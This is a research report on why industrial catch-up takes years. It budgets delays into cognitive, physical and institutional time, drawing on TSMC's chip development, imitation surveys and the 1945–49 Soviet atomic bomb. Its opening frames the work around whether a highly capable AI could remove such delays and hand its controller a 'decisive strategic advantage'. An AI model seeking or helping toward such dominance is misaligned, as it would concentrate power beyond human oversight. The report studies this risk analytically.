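# How long industrial catch-up takes: the cognitive, physical and institutional parts of the delay

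## What a catch-up delay is and how its time can be divided

Industrial catch-up is the process by which a country or firm becomes able to make something that others already make. It tends to take years, even when the follower can buy the finished product, take it apart and read the patents. The catch-up delay is the time between a stated start (the first production elsewhere, or the follower's decision to begin) and a stated finish by the follower (the first working unit, volume production or profit). That time is spent on very different kinds of work: working out a design, building a plant, running the plant until its output is good enough to sell, and getting approval and money for all of it.

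Economists have long studied catch-up delays to explain why some countries grew rich by imitation and others did not. People who think about artificial intelligence have a newer reason to ask how the time was spent. If most of it was spent understanding the technology, a very capable AI could remove most of the delay, and whoever controlled that AI might acquire a weapon or a chip industry very quickly. If most of it was spent pouring concrete, waiting for machines and obtaining permits, the delay would persist despite a large increase in intelligence and would give some protection against sudden shifts of power.

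*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, starts from two opposed pictures of how AI might develop. In the older one, a single project builds an AI that improves itself and gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Critics of that picture expect something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that trade with and steal from one another. How fast rivals can copy matters a great deal to this dispute. A long delay keeps a newcomer from leaping past everyone, but it also keeps everyone else from catching a newcomer who has somehow got ahead.

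### The three parts and their borderline cases

The cognitive part of the delay is the time people spend finding out what to build and how it works, including designing, calculating and interpreting test results. The physical part is the time spent obtaining materials and equipment, building plants and running them until output is acceptable. The institutional part is the time taken up by decisions, finance, permits, regulation, staffing, management and politics. A time budget is a table that assigns the months of one project to these parts, with a range where the assignment is uncertain.

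Many months of a catch-up delay are hard to assign to its cognitive, physical or institutional part. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) contains a hard case for each part. Chiang left Hewlett-Packard in 1997 to run research and development at TSMC, a Taiwanese chip maker that was then ten years old and, according to the interviewer, not a leader in technology.

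The cognitive part of the delay is best estimated as a range, because some waiting can be counted as either cognitive or physical. For example, a chip engineer with an idea sends a batch of silicon wafers through the fab (the factory that makes the chips), then waits for them to come out before measuring anything. The time in the machines looks physical, because no amount of thought makes a furnace run faster. But the engineer is waiting only to learn something, and one who understood the process perfectly would not have needed the batch. The lower estimate of the cognitive part therefore leaves out the waiting, and the upper estimate includes it.

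Physical delays can be hard to separate from cognitive ones. For the 0.18 micron chip generation, named after the size of its smallest features, TSMC changed the insulator between the metal lines to a glass spun onto the wafer as a liquid. The glass was cheaper, gave a flatter surface and passed every reliability test in R&D, but the chips developed reliability problems when produced at large volume. Chiang's engineers worked through Christmas, New Year and Chinese New Year to put the older material back, and the generation came out late. Fixing a production line is physical work under the definition above, yet the cause was ignorance. Chiang guesses that the new film shrank differently as the solvent baked out, but admits he cannot explain it further. Texas Instruments also tested the material, passed it and ran into the same trouble, though a better theorist might have rejected it in advance.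 These months count as physical because the fault appeared only when the plant ran at volume.

Chiang's recruitment is the hard case for the institutional part. He and TSMC talked for about half a year before he accepted the job, and he was the fourth head of R&D during the development of a single chip generation. Recruitment and turnover are clearly institutional matters, but hiring Chiang also brought TSMC knowledge. Chiang says he took no documents from Hewlett-Packard, but what he had learned there helped with some of the five major technical problems that were holding the generation up. In the budget, the negotiation is therefore institutional time and the problem-solving after it is cognitive time. A firm that already had the know-how could have skipped both the negotiation and the problem-solving.

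All of this comes from one man's memory about twenty-five years after the events. The account is useful for testing definitions, but it is weak evidence of how large the parts of the delay usually are.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The share of the delay assigned to each part depends on when the delay is taken to begin. If it begins with the first production elsewhere, it includes the years in which the follower had not noticed the product, did not think it worth making, or could not raise the money. Most of that time is institutional. If it begins with the follower's decision to make the product, those years are excluded, so the cognitive and physical shares rise even though the history is the same. In a 1961 paper on international trade and technical change, the economist M. V. Posner made a related distinction between the time firms take to react to a new foreign product and the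 time they take to learn to make it.

The choice of end point matters at least as much. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, a mathematical study of how firms bring new processes into use, separates time-to-market from time-to-volume. Between the two lies the production ramp, the period from a plant's first output to its planned volume and quality. A delay measured to the first working unit leaves out the ramp, while one measured to profit may extend well past it. The right end point depends on the purpose. A government that wants a nuclear deterrent may care most about the first working device, while a chip company needs to produce in volume. If one industry's delay is measured to the first unit and another's to volume, the difference in end points can be mistaken for a difference between the industries.

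Whether a company counts as a follower depends on how one describes the product. By Chiang's account, IBM had worked on copper wiring for chips for more than ten years when TSMC, which had no experience with copper, decided to adopt it. TSMC was therefore the follower in copper. But Chiang also says that after IBM's choice of insulator failed, TSMC became the first company to ship production wafers that combined copper with a new kind of insulator, so it had nobody to catch up with on the combination.

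Some projects never catch up by any measure, and leaving them out of an average introduces survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its successes.

### Time spent and time saved

Even when the dates are settled and every month has been labelled cognitive, physical or institutional, a perfect designer would usually save less time than the cognitive share, because tasks overlap.

The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's total length. *Ten Best Practices*, the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance, defines it as the longest path through the sequence of activities. A task's total float is the amount of time it can slip before the finish date moves, and shortening a task that has float does not make the project finish sooner.

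A hypothetical factory takes 10 months to approve, 12 to design, 24 to build and 12 to ramp up production. Design starts after approval, and construction can start when the design is half done. Approval therefore runs to month 10, design from month 10 to month 22, construction from month 16 to month 40, and the ramp from month 40 to month 52. The four durations add up to 58 months, but the total is 52 because the second half of the design overlaps with construction.

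Design occupies 12 of the 52 months, but making it instant would save only 6. Construction would start at month 10 instead of month 16, everything after it would happen six months earlier, and the factory would reach volume at month 46.

The same exercise works for the other tasks, given one more assumption, that the ramp cannot begin until the design is complete.

| Task | Part | Months it occupies | Months saved if it took no time |
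|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Institutional | 10 | 10 |
| Design | Cognitive | 12 | 6 |
| Construction | Physical | 24 | 18 |
| Production ramp | Physical, on its own line | 12 | 12 |

Instant construction saves 18 months rather than 24, because the ramp must then wait for the second half of the design. Instant design saves 6 months, but making both instant saves 30, which is 6 more than the two separate savings combined. Speeding up design also has diminishing returns. Doubling its speed saves 3 months, a tenfold speed-up saves 5.4, and no speed-up saves more than 6.

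The time spent on one part of a delay is therefore different from the time that would be saved if that part vanished. Only the time saved bears directly on what an AI could do, and it is harder to work out. A historian can often find out when design work began and ended, but finding out which tasks were waiting for which others requires either a schedule, which may not have survived, or a good deal of judgement.

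A task with time to spare in the original plan can also become critical when other tasks are shortened. GAO's *Best Practice 6* tells auditors to review near-critical paths because they are likely to overtake the critical path and drive the schedule. Suppose the factory also needs a machine that the firm orders on approval and that arrives 28 months later, at month 38. In the original plan, the machine arrives two months before the building is ready. With instant design, the building is ready at month 34 but has to wait for the machine, so the project ends at month 50 and the saving is 2 months instead of 6.

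The calculation may underestimate the time saved because it holds the rest of the project fixed. Instant design saves 6 months if the factory and its dependencies stay the same. But if design took almost no effort, a clever enough designer might produce a different factory, one that can be built faster or doesn't need the machine with the long delivery time. The firm might also prepare the drawings and the permit application together. How much time these changes could save depends on the industry.

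### Why the production ramp is mixed

The division into parts works least well for the ramp. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes the ramp as the period in which a process goes from small, laboratory-like batches to high volume. The firm has a written recipe, but the plant does not quite run according to it. The workers are less specialized than those in the laboratory, the equipment cannot always hold the tolerances, and the chemistry may behave differently at ten kilograms than at ten grams. Yield, the share of units that work, is low at first. Terwiesch and Xu call closing this gap between recipe and practice "learning."

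That learning comes in rounds. A learning cycle is one round of making a batch, testing it, finding the fault and changing the process. To a first approximation:

ramp time = number of learning cycles × length of one cycle

Better understanding reduces the number of cycles, because engineers waste fewer batches on wrong guesses when they can diagnose faults correctly. The length of each cycle depends largely on physics and equipment.

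Chiang used the same arithmetic to explain how quickly TSMC developed new processes, a stage before the ramp. Managers from other chip makers, who were TSMC customers, had asked him how it could finish a chip generation in a year or a year and a half when they needed two. He told them that a generation took about six learning cycles, and that his engineers worked three shifts while theirs worked one, so his wafers moved through the fab day and night. He said his wafers therefore went three times faster, and that he would still beat a competitor who was twice as smart.

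The figures around the boast support a smaller speed advantage than three to one. Six cycles in two years is four months per cycle, and six cycles in twelve to eighteen months is two to three months per cycle, which is 1.3 to 2 times as fast. Chiang himself conceded that three to one was a little exaggerated, since night shifts are not very effective. If "twice smarter" means needing half as many cycles, the cleverer company finishes in twelve months and at least draws level with TSMC. With the full factor of three, TSMC would have finished in eight months and won easily. The anecdote therefore shows that the two factors multiply, not that speed beats intelligence. It also shows that staffing can change the length of a cycle, along with physics and equipment, so the time wafers sit overnight because nobody is there to move them is an institutional part of the delay.

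Other work on chip factories fits the formula. A contributor to FabTime, a trade newsletter, argued that the time a wafer spends in the factory affects yield mainly through cycles of learning, and much less through dirt it might pick up while waiting. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that improvement came from deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, not as a by-product of volume. This matters for the AI question because thinking could do little to speed up yield gains that came simply from processing more wafers.

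Terwiesch and Xu build on an earlier model in which each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort. Suppose a plant needs to raise its yield from 20 percent to 90 percent. Waste has to fall from 80 percent to 10 percent, which is three halvings. If each halving takes two cycles of two months, the ramp takes six cycles, or twelve months, as in the invented factory. Engineers who understood the process well enough to halve the waste in every cycle would need six months. Engineers who understood it completely would still want to spend two months running one batch to confirm that they were right.

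The formula is a simplification that counts only the cycles that have to wait for each other, since real plants run many batches at once. Experiments also take capacity away from making goods for sale, as *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* stresses, and a firm short of cash may run fewer of them than its engineers would like. More ideas do not always help, either. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, every change to the recipe makes some of what the plant has learned obsolete, and under some conditions (a poorly understood process, a short product life, steeply growing demand, difficult learning) it is best to delay changes, even when they cost nothing.

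Any single label for the ramp is therefore a convention. In this report the ramp counts as physical but has its own line in every time budget, so that a reader who disagrees can move it. If the whole ramp is counted as physical in the invented factory, perfect understanding saves only the 6 months of design on the critical path. If perfect understanding also cuts the ramp from 12 months to 2, it saves 16 of the 52 months.

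### Tacit knowledge

Written recipes also fall short because they leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have from practice and that nobody has written down in usable form. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes its sociological definition from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, which adds that perhaps nobody can write such knowledge down. Explicit knowledge can be passed on in documents and computer files, but tacit knowledge mostly moves with the people who have it, and otherwise the follower has to develop it again.

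The need for tacit knowledge can lengthen all three parts of the delay, most obviously the cognitive part. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the historical record and designers' recollections that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, starting again would be more like reinvention than copying. The recollections deserve a little caution, because designers have some reason to rate their own craft highly. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi give an example of how badly even excellent physicists can misjudge this kind of work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists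 had underestimated.

Missing know-how adds learning cycles to the physical part of the delay. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* points out that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the plant where they develop it, so a firm loses part of that knowledge when it moves the process to another plant. The new plant has to relearn it by processing real wafers. This can happen even within a single company, when the new plant has every document and nothing is kept secret from it.

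The institutional part grows because the follower has to find, persuade and keep people who have the needed knowledge. TSMC's half-year of talks with Chiang is a small example. Organizations also have their own know-how about running big projects, which a country cannot get from a textbook. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions capable of building and managing a large construction project among the things a country needs for a nuclear weapon, along with physicists, computational power, processing plants and money.

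### Earlier three-way divisions

The economics of innovation already has a similar three-part division of catch-up. *Capabilities Accumulation and Development* (Dosi and Yu, 2018) uses a scheme that Dosi first set out in 1984. It distinguishes scientific knowledge and technology, the "economic machine" of production, investment and income distribution, and the system of social relations and institutions. These parts resemble cognitive, physical and institutional time, but they are parts of a whole economy rather than of one project's time budget. Investment, for instance, belongs to the economic machine, but this report counts the months a firm spends raising the money as institutional time.

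Their substantive claims apply here better than their categories do. They argue that a backward firm doesn't adopt the best technique because it doesn't know how. They suggest that even with the same blueprints and equipment as other firms, its performance might still differ widely from theirs, just as cooks with the same recipe produce very different dinners. They also argue that firms with similar capabilities may imitate each other very quickly, with or without patents. If that is right, the length of a delay depends heavily on what the follower could already do at the start, and two projects with the same product and the same dates may divide their time quite differently.

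Dosi and Yu treat technological and organizational learning as necessary but not sufficient for success, which they explain by how well the three systems fit together. This resembles the critical path, where the value of speeding up one task depends on the state of the others. They also describe how firms often acquire a foreign technology, adapt it to local conditions, and then create something new. Each stage takes some thinking, some building and some negotiation, so a time budget that recorded only "acquisition took three years" would not show how much of that time a better mind could have saved.

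## What studies of many imitations measure

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first attempt to measure the cost and time of imitation across many products. They gathered data from major firms in the northeastern United States on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, an imitator spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long.

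An imitator can take the finished product apart and already knows that it works, yet in the study this saved only 30 percent of the time. That is some evidence that finding out what to build isn't the main reason catching up is slow, and that a much better mind would not speed it up much. This may well be true of some products, but the study supports it less than it first appears to.

### What the 1981 study counted

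Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* defines imitation cost as everything the imitator spends on developing and introducing its version: applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the innovator holds a patent, the cost of inventing around it counts too. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's applied research, if it did any, to the day its product goes on sale.

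Measured imitation time runs from the start of work to the first sale. It therefore leaves out the time before work starts, which is mostly institutional, and most of the production ramp. The imitators were also presumably not beginners. A chemical company copying another chemical company's product already has chemists, suppliers and a working plant.

Mansfield's later accounts of the study give only totals, so they don't show at which stages the imitators saved money. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield 1988) breaks costs down by stage, but for innovations rather than imitations, using 50 matched pairs of American and Japanese firms and products introduced in 1985.

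| Stage | Share of innovation cost, United States (%) | Share of innovation cost, Japan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 18 | 14 |
| Product specifications | 8 | 7 |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 17 | 16 |
| Tooling, equipment and facilities | 23 | 44 |
| Manufacturing start-up | 17 | 10 |
| Marketing start-up | 17 | 8 |

An American imitator who skipped applied research and specifications, and paid full price for the rest, would save 26 percent of the cost. One who could also skip the prototype would save 43 percent. Imitators in the 1981 study saved 35 percent on average, which is roughly what one would expect if they skipped much of the early work but paid in full for tooling and start-up. This is only a plausibility check, since it combines two samples from different years. It also can't be used to estimate the time saved, because a stage's share of the cost may differ from its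 share of the time. A pilot plant, for example, might take a sixth of the money and a third of the time, or the reverse.

### Whether a finished product saves only 30 percent of the time

The 48 products varied widely around the average. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more than 100 percent of it. The average saving of about 30 percent is therefore a poor guess for any particular product.

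Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that much of the variation in relative cost was associated with the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, whether the product was a drug regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether it was a new use for a material patented by another firm. The research share would be expected to matter if imitators save mainly on research. The drug rules are an institutional factor, since a regulator may require tests from the second firm regardless of what the first has learned.

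For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases the innovator had a technological edge, which Mansfield often traces to know-how from long experience with related products and processes. Patents do not disclose this tacit knowledge, so the imitator has to pay to develop it again.

One objection to the 30 percent figure is that imitators may be in less of a hurry than innovators. A firm can often finish a project sooner by spending more, and Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) had already studied this trade-off with data on 29 product innovations in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*. Suppose an innovator took 40 months and an imitator took 28, but the imitator could have finished in 20 with the innovator's budget and urgency. Having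 a finished product to copy could then have cut the time in half, but the measured saving would be only 30 percent.

Imitators may, however, have been in as much of a hurry as innovators, or more. A firm losing customers to a rival has a strong reason to rush, while the innovator may not have known that anyone was competing with it. Products that were relatively cheap to imitate also tended to be relatively quick to imitate, which is mild evidence against the objection. If imitators had differed mainly in how much delay they accepted to save money, the cheap imitations would have been the slow ones. But the same pattern would appear if all the imitators had worked at the same leisurely pace, so a weaker form of the objection still stands.

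Repeated research is a bigger problem for the inference, because it changes what the remaining 70 percent consists of. The best evidence on it comes from a Yale University survey of 650 research managers in 130 American industries. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports how the managers rated ways of learning about a rival's technology on a scale from 1 to 7. Independent R&D had the highest average score, 5.00 for products and 4.76 for manufacturing processes. Taking the rival's product apart came second for products, at 4.83, but scored 4.07 for processes. Hiring the rival's researchers scored a little above 4 for both.

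Imitators spend a good part of their time finding out things that the innovator already knows. Suppose an innovator takes 100 weeks, 50 of them on research and design. An imitator that can skip 30 weeks of that work but has to repeat the other 20 takes 70 weeks. Someone who understood the product completely from the first day would take 50 weeks, if no stages overlapped. The imitator's 30 percent saving measures how much knowledge reached it, which is less than the 50 percent of the original job that was cognitive. The real split could be quite different, but the 30 percent saving is not an upper limit on what better understanding would save.

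Rivals had already imitated 34 of the 48 products, but the other 14 had no imitator yet, so a third objection, that the sample contains only finished imitations, is not quite right. For those 14, the innovating firms supplied estimates that Mansfield and his co-authors considered reliable, though an innovator may well overestimate how hard its product is to copy. The estimates could move the result noticeably in either direction. Assuming the average of 0.70 covers all 48 products, the real imitations averaged about 0.58 if the estimates averaged 1.0, and about 0.78 if they averaged 0.5.

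The sample does not include firms that tried to imitate and gave up. Rivals had imitated about 60 percent of the patented, successful innovations within four years of their introduction. Mansfield stresses how high this share is, given that people expect a patent to keep imitators out. About 40 percent still had no imitator after four years, but the figure does not show whether firms had tried and failed, were still working on an imitation or had never tried.

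Mansfield's 1988 article came closest to dividing the time saved by stage. He asked 30 matched pairs of American and Japanese firms how long they had spent on new products that used technology from outside the firm and on products that used their own. Many of the products with outside technology imitated others in important respects. In the American firms, outside technology shortened development, the stage that ends when the product exists, but commercialization, the stage from there to the first sale, took longer than for products that used the firm's own technology. Overall, the American firms saved very little time. The Japanese firms saved about 25 percent overall, including about 10 percent of the time spent on commercialization.

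Mansfield compared each firm with itself, so the percentages are not exactly comparable with those of 1981. Still, the Japanese result is close to the earlier 30 percent and the American one is close to zero, even though the firms were in the same industries during the same decade. How much time borrowed knowledge saves seems to depend a good deal on what a firm does once it has a working product. The American firms then put more of their effort into marketing, while the Japanese firms were more likely to adapt the product technically and make it cheaper to produce.

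### How long duplication takes in months and years

A ratio of 0.70 does not show whether imitation takes six months or six years. Levin and colleagues asked directly how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market. They chose this wording because firms can trade time against cost. The table groups the median answers for new products in 129 industries.

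| Type of new product | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years | Timely duplication not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |

Managers asked how long it takes to duplicate a major product usually answered one to three years. For a typical product without a patent, they usually answered less than a year. Their answers for processes were similar but slightly longer. These are opinions about an industry in general, so they are weaker evidence than records of actual projects. But managers could also answer that duplication was impossible, which a sample of finished imitations cannot show.

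In the median industry, managers put the cost of duplicating a major unpatented product at 51 to 75 percent of the innovator's R&D cost. The 1981 study's figure of 65 percent falls inside that range, but the agreement is weak because Mansfield and his co-authors also counted the costs of the factory and the start-up.

Patents considerably lengthen the times in the table, and the extra months are hard to classify as either cognitive or institutional delay. An engineer inventing around a patent is doing cognitive work, but the work is needed only because of a legal rule. If a government ignored the patent, as some have done in wartime, that part of the delay would disappear without any change in the engineer's ability.

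Levin and colleagues also report that, in another of Mansfield's studies, the median firm in nine of ten industries said rivals usually learned the nature and operation of a new product within six to twelve months. Duplicating a major product takes one to three years, so a rival often knows roughly what it is and how it works long before it can sell its own version. For a typical unpatented product, learning about it and duplicating it take about equally long.

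In the median industry, managers thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and six to ten a typical one. This fits Dosi and Yu's argument that firms with similar capabilities can imitate each other quickly. The estimate of one to three years applies to those few firms, and is little guide to how long a company or country would take if it had to acquire the capabilities first. Duplication was very expensive in guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, even though patents offered little protection there. Levin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of taking apart such complex products.

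All these imitators worked against the wishes of the firm that had the knowledge. In 1977, David Teece studied 26 projects in which multinational firms cooperated in transferring technology abroad. Passing on and absorbing the know-how took 19 percent of total project cost on average, with a range from 2 to 59 percent. That is a substantial cost even with the owner's drawings and engineers, but most of the money in the average project went on other things, chiefly the plant itself. These figures measure cost rather than time, so they cannot go directly into a time budget.

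### Why countries take decades

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimate how long technologies take to reach whole countries. In their sample of 139 countries and 25 major technologies from the last 200 years, the average adoption lag is 42 years. That is more than ten times the one to three years that the Yale managers gave for copying a major product.

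Comin and Mestieri infer the lags from diffusion curves. For telephones, they plot the logarithm of the number of lines relative to GDP against time, with one curve for each country. The curves have roughly the same shape, steep at first and flatter later, but they are shifted vertically and horizontally from one another. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), whose method they use, estimated when the technology had arrived from the horizontal shift. Comin and Mestieri also interpret the vertical shift, as how intensively a country uses the technology once it has it.

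The reason that a curve's shape can date an arrival lies in the model behind it. A technology appears somewhere in the world in year *τ*, and improved versions of it, called vintages, keep appearing afterwards. A country with an adoption lag of *D* years can use only vintages that are at least *D* years old. In year *t* it therefore has *s* = *t* − *τ* − *D* years' worth of vintages to work with. The productivity of the technology in that country includes the factor

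(1 − e^(−γs/(μ−1)))^(μ−1)

where γ is the rate at which vintages improve, and μ is a number above 1 that is higher when one vintage is a poorer substitute for another. When *s* is small, this factor grows at a rate of about (μ − 1)/*s* per year. Ten years after arrival it grows about twice as fast as it does twenty years after arrival, and eventually the growth fades out. Use of the technology follows the same pattern, because higher productivity makes it cheaper.

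The timing of the bend thus gives *s*, from which *D* can be calculated. A permanent tax on telephones would lower the whole curve but leave the bend in the same year. If two countries have curves of the same shape but one curve bends 30 years later, that country's estimated lag is 30 years longer. Comin and Mestieri also allow for the effect of income on demand and for costs that affect all technologies in a country alike. But something that held back one technology only in its early years, such as a war that stopped the laying of telephone cable, could still look like a late arrival.

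A country's adoption lag starts when the technology is invented, anywhere in the world, so it includes the years when nobody in the country is trying to adopt it. If the eventual project takes 3 years, a 42-year lag includes 39 years of waiting. Even a 10-year project would leave 32 years of waiting, about three quarters of the total. Lags of decades for countries are therefore compatible with imitation times of a few years for firms.

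The end point is also different. Adoption in these estimates means use, so a country that imports all its telephones has adopted the telephone. Learning to manufacture them might take much longer or might never happen. The 42 years are therefore not an estimate of industrial catch-up in the sense used here. But they make it hard to blame the long lags mainly on the difficulty of understanding a design, because a country can use a telephone exchange it could not have designed.

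The 90th percentile of the lags is ten times the 10th, and the lags have shortened over the two centuries, more so in the countries that used to be slowest, so 42 years is not a forecast for the next technology. Intensity of use, however, has not converged. On average, non-Western countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as Western countries do, and the gap is wider for recent technologies. Measuring the time to widespread use instead of the time to arrival would therefore show much less progress.

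Long waits also occur among firms in rich countries. Industrial robots were largely an American invention, and firms could buy them. Yet Mansfield found that, across ten American industries, it took an average of about 12 years from the first use of robots in an industry for half of its major potential users to begin using them. In Japan it took about 8 years across four industries. He attributes Japan's faster spread entirely to its later start, which let firms learn from experience elsewhere. This shortened the cognitive part of the delay, though the learning involved was different from working out how to build a robot.

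Once firms had started using robots, the Japanese ones also used far more per employee, and Mansfield's main explanation is financial. Japanese firms often invested in robots with an expected return of 20 percent, while American firms frequently required 30 percent or more. He estimates that the Japanese firms' robot use would have fallen by at least half if they had applied the American standard.

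## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

From August 1945 the Soviet Union, unlike many late adopters, put catching up ahead of every other claim on its labour and materials. It tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test on 16 July 1945. Soviet intelligence had obtained a detailed description of the American bomb before the main effort began. The case therefore gives some idea of how long catching up takes when a state gives the work almost unlimited priority and already has much of the technical information it needs.

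### From a small laboratory to the test

In the autumn of 1941, a Soviet agent in London passed on a British committee's finding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it for about a year. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway suggests this was because the German army was approaching Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation.

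In September 1942 Stalin ordered a study of whether a bomb was possible, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) gives a detailed chronology based on Russian documents and memoirs. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. Even in May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria, with a directorate below it to manage the mines, plants and laboratories. A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium, or highly enriched uranium, which a plant separates from natural uranium. The Soviet Union worked on both, but plutonium came first. The plutonium route required a small experimental reactor, a much larger production reactor, a chemical plant to separate the plutonium and another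 plant to turn it into metal parts.

Kurchatov started the experimental reactor on 25 December 1946. Engineers had begun designing the production reactor nine months earlier, without waiting for its results. The production reactor, in the Urals, reached full power on 22 June 1948, and the separation plant delivered its first product in February 1949. The reactor had broken down several times by then, and its operators shut it for major repairs from January to the end of March. The last plant finished the plutonium parts at the beginning of August, and the bomb test followed later that month.

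Holloway recalled in his interview that the reactor was closed for a year. Shamberg's dates are more likely to be right, because the test came only 14 months after the reactor started, and a year's closure would have left two months to make plutonium.

Meanwhile, in April 1946, the government founded a weapons laboratory at Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, to develop the bomb itself. In June it issued a decree requiring experimental models by September 1947. The site had few usable buildings, and research there began only in the spring of 1947. In a second decree, in February 1948, the government acknowledged that the main components were late, blamed unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties, and moved the deadline to March 1949. The designers had solved all their design problems by January 1949, but they went on testing until August.

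The date shocked the Americans, most of whom had expected their monopoly to last longer. But the bomb was about two years late by Kurchatov's original plan, which had scheduled it for 1947.

### How long uranium held up the reactors

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, had secretly secured 97 percent of the world's known supply, according to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of very pure uranium metal for the experimental reactor alone. The first Soviet mine for the project, which began work in 1943, had a target of 4 tons of uranium salts a year. At that rate, filling the reactor would have taken more than twelve years. In April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, and donkeys and camels carried ore down from the Pamir Mountains.

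The Soviet Union got the uranium it needed for its experimental reactor from Germany, where a Soviet mission found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in the spring of 1945. A factory near Moscow turned this material into metal between June and November 1946, and the reactor started in December. Kurchatov had been working on the reactor since 1943, and the Moscow Electrode Plant had a process for making its other main material, pure graphite, by August 1945. Uranium therefore held up the reactor for most of the 16 months between the order for a crash programme and the start-up.

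Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved a year, according to Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb. Production figures roughly support him. Eastern European mines yielded 60 tons of uranium in ore during 1946, enough to fill the reactor, but much of that ore was mined only late in the year, and the factory had needed six months to turn the German compounds into metal. Without the German uranium, the reactor would probably have started in the second half of 1947, a delay of six months to a year.

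The effect of the uranium shortage on the production reactor is less clear. By the end of 1947, Eastern Europe and Soviet Central Asia had together supplied at least 335 tons of uranium, about seven times what the experimental reactor held. Shamberg records breakdowns at the production reactor but no period when it was finished but lacked fuel. The shortage probably delayed it mainly by delaying the experimental reactor, whose measurements determined the size and operating conditions of the larger one.

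A reactor that used heavy water instead of graphite would have needed at most a tenth as much uranium. But the Soviet Union had no heavy water either, according to The New York Review of Books's review of Holloway's book. The first Soviet experimental heavy-water reactor was not ready until April 1949.

Obtaining materials counts as physical time, but the uranium shortage also had an institutional cause. Uranium proved fairly plentiful once governments looked for it, and the Soviet Union had hardly looked. If Stalin had given the mines the same priority in 1943 as he did in 1945, Kurchatov might have had uranium metal sooner, though this would have taken people and equipment from the army in the middle of the war.

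### The time budget

The chain of tasks that ended last ran through the plutonium. The table divides the 49 months by what that chain was waiting for.

| Period | What the project was waiting for | Months | Institutional | Cognitive | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 1945 | The order for a crash programme | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| August 1945 to December 1946 | Uranium metal and the experimental reactor | 16 | 0–4 | 0–6 | 6–16 |
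| December 1946 to June 1948 | The production reactor | 18 | 0 | 0–3 | 15–18 |
| June 1948 to August 1949 | Enough plutonium (production ramp) | 13 | 0 | 0–3 | 10–13 |
| August 1949 | Final assembly and the test | 1 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Total | | 49 | 1–5 | 0–13 | 31–48 |

The ranges are judgements, and some are little better than guesses. The 4 institutional months in the second row cover the rest of 1945, when officials were still assembling the organization and the German uranium had not yet gone to the factory. The 6 cognitive months are the time the factory took to learn to make the metal. The upper figure for the production reactor includes 3 months when its builders may have been waiting for measurements from the experimental one. The 3 months in the ramp are the shutdown of early 1949, which a better designer might have avoided.

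The physicists had work to do, but the cognitive minimum is zero because that work may never have delayed the plutonium. On these figures, the physical part made up between 63 and 98 percent of the delay.

The delay is 83 months if counted from an earlier date, September 1942, when Stalin ordered the feasibility study. For the first 35 of those months the project was small and had low priority for people and materials, mainly because the country was fighting for its survival. If those months count as institutional delay, the institutional part rises to between 35 and 39 months, nearly half of the total.

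### What priority and prison labour did

After August 1945, raising money, obtaining permission and finding staff took almost no time on the plutonium chain. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." The Special Committee could give binding orders to any ministry, and other departments had no right to interfere with its plants or ask what they were doing. The head of the State Planning Committee was a member, and a new section of his organization handled the project's plans and finance.

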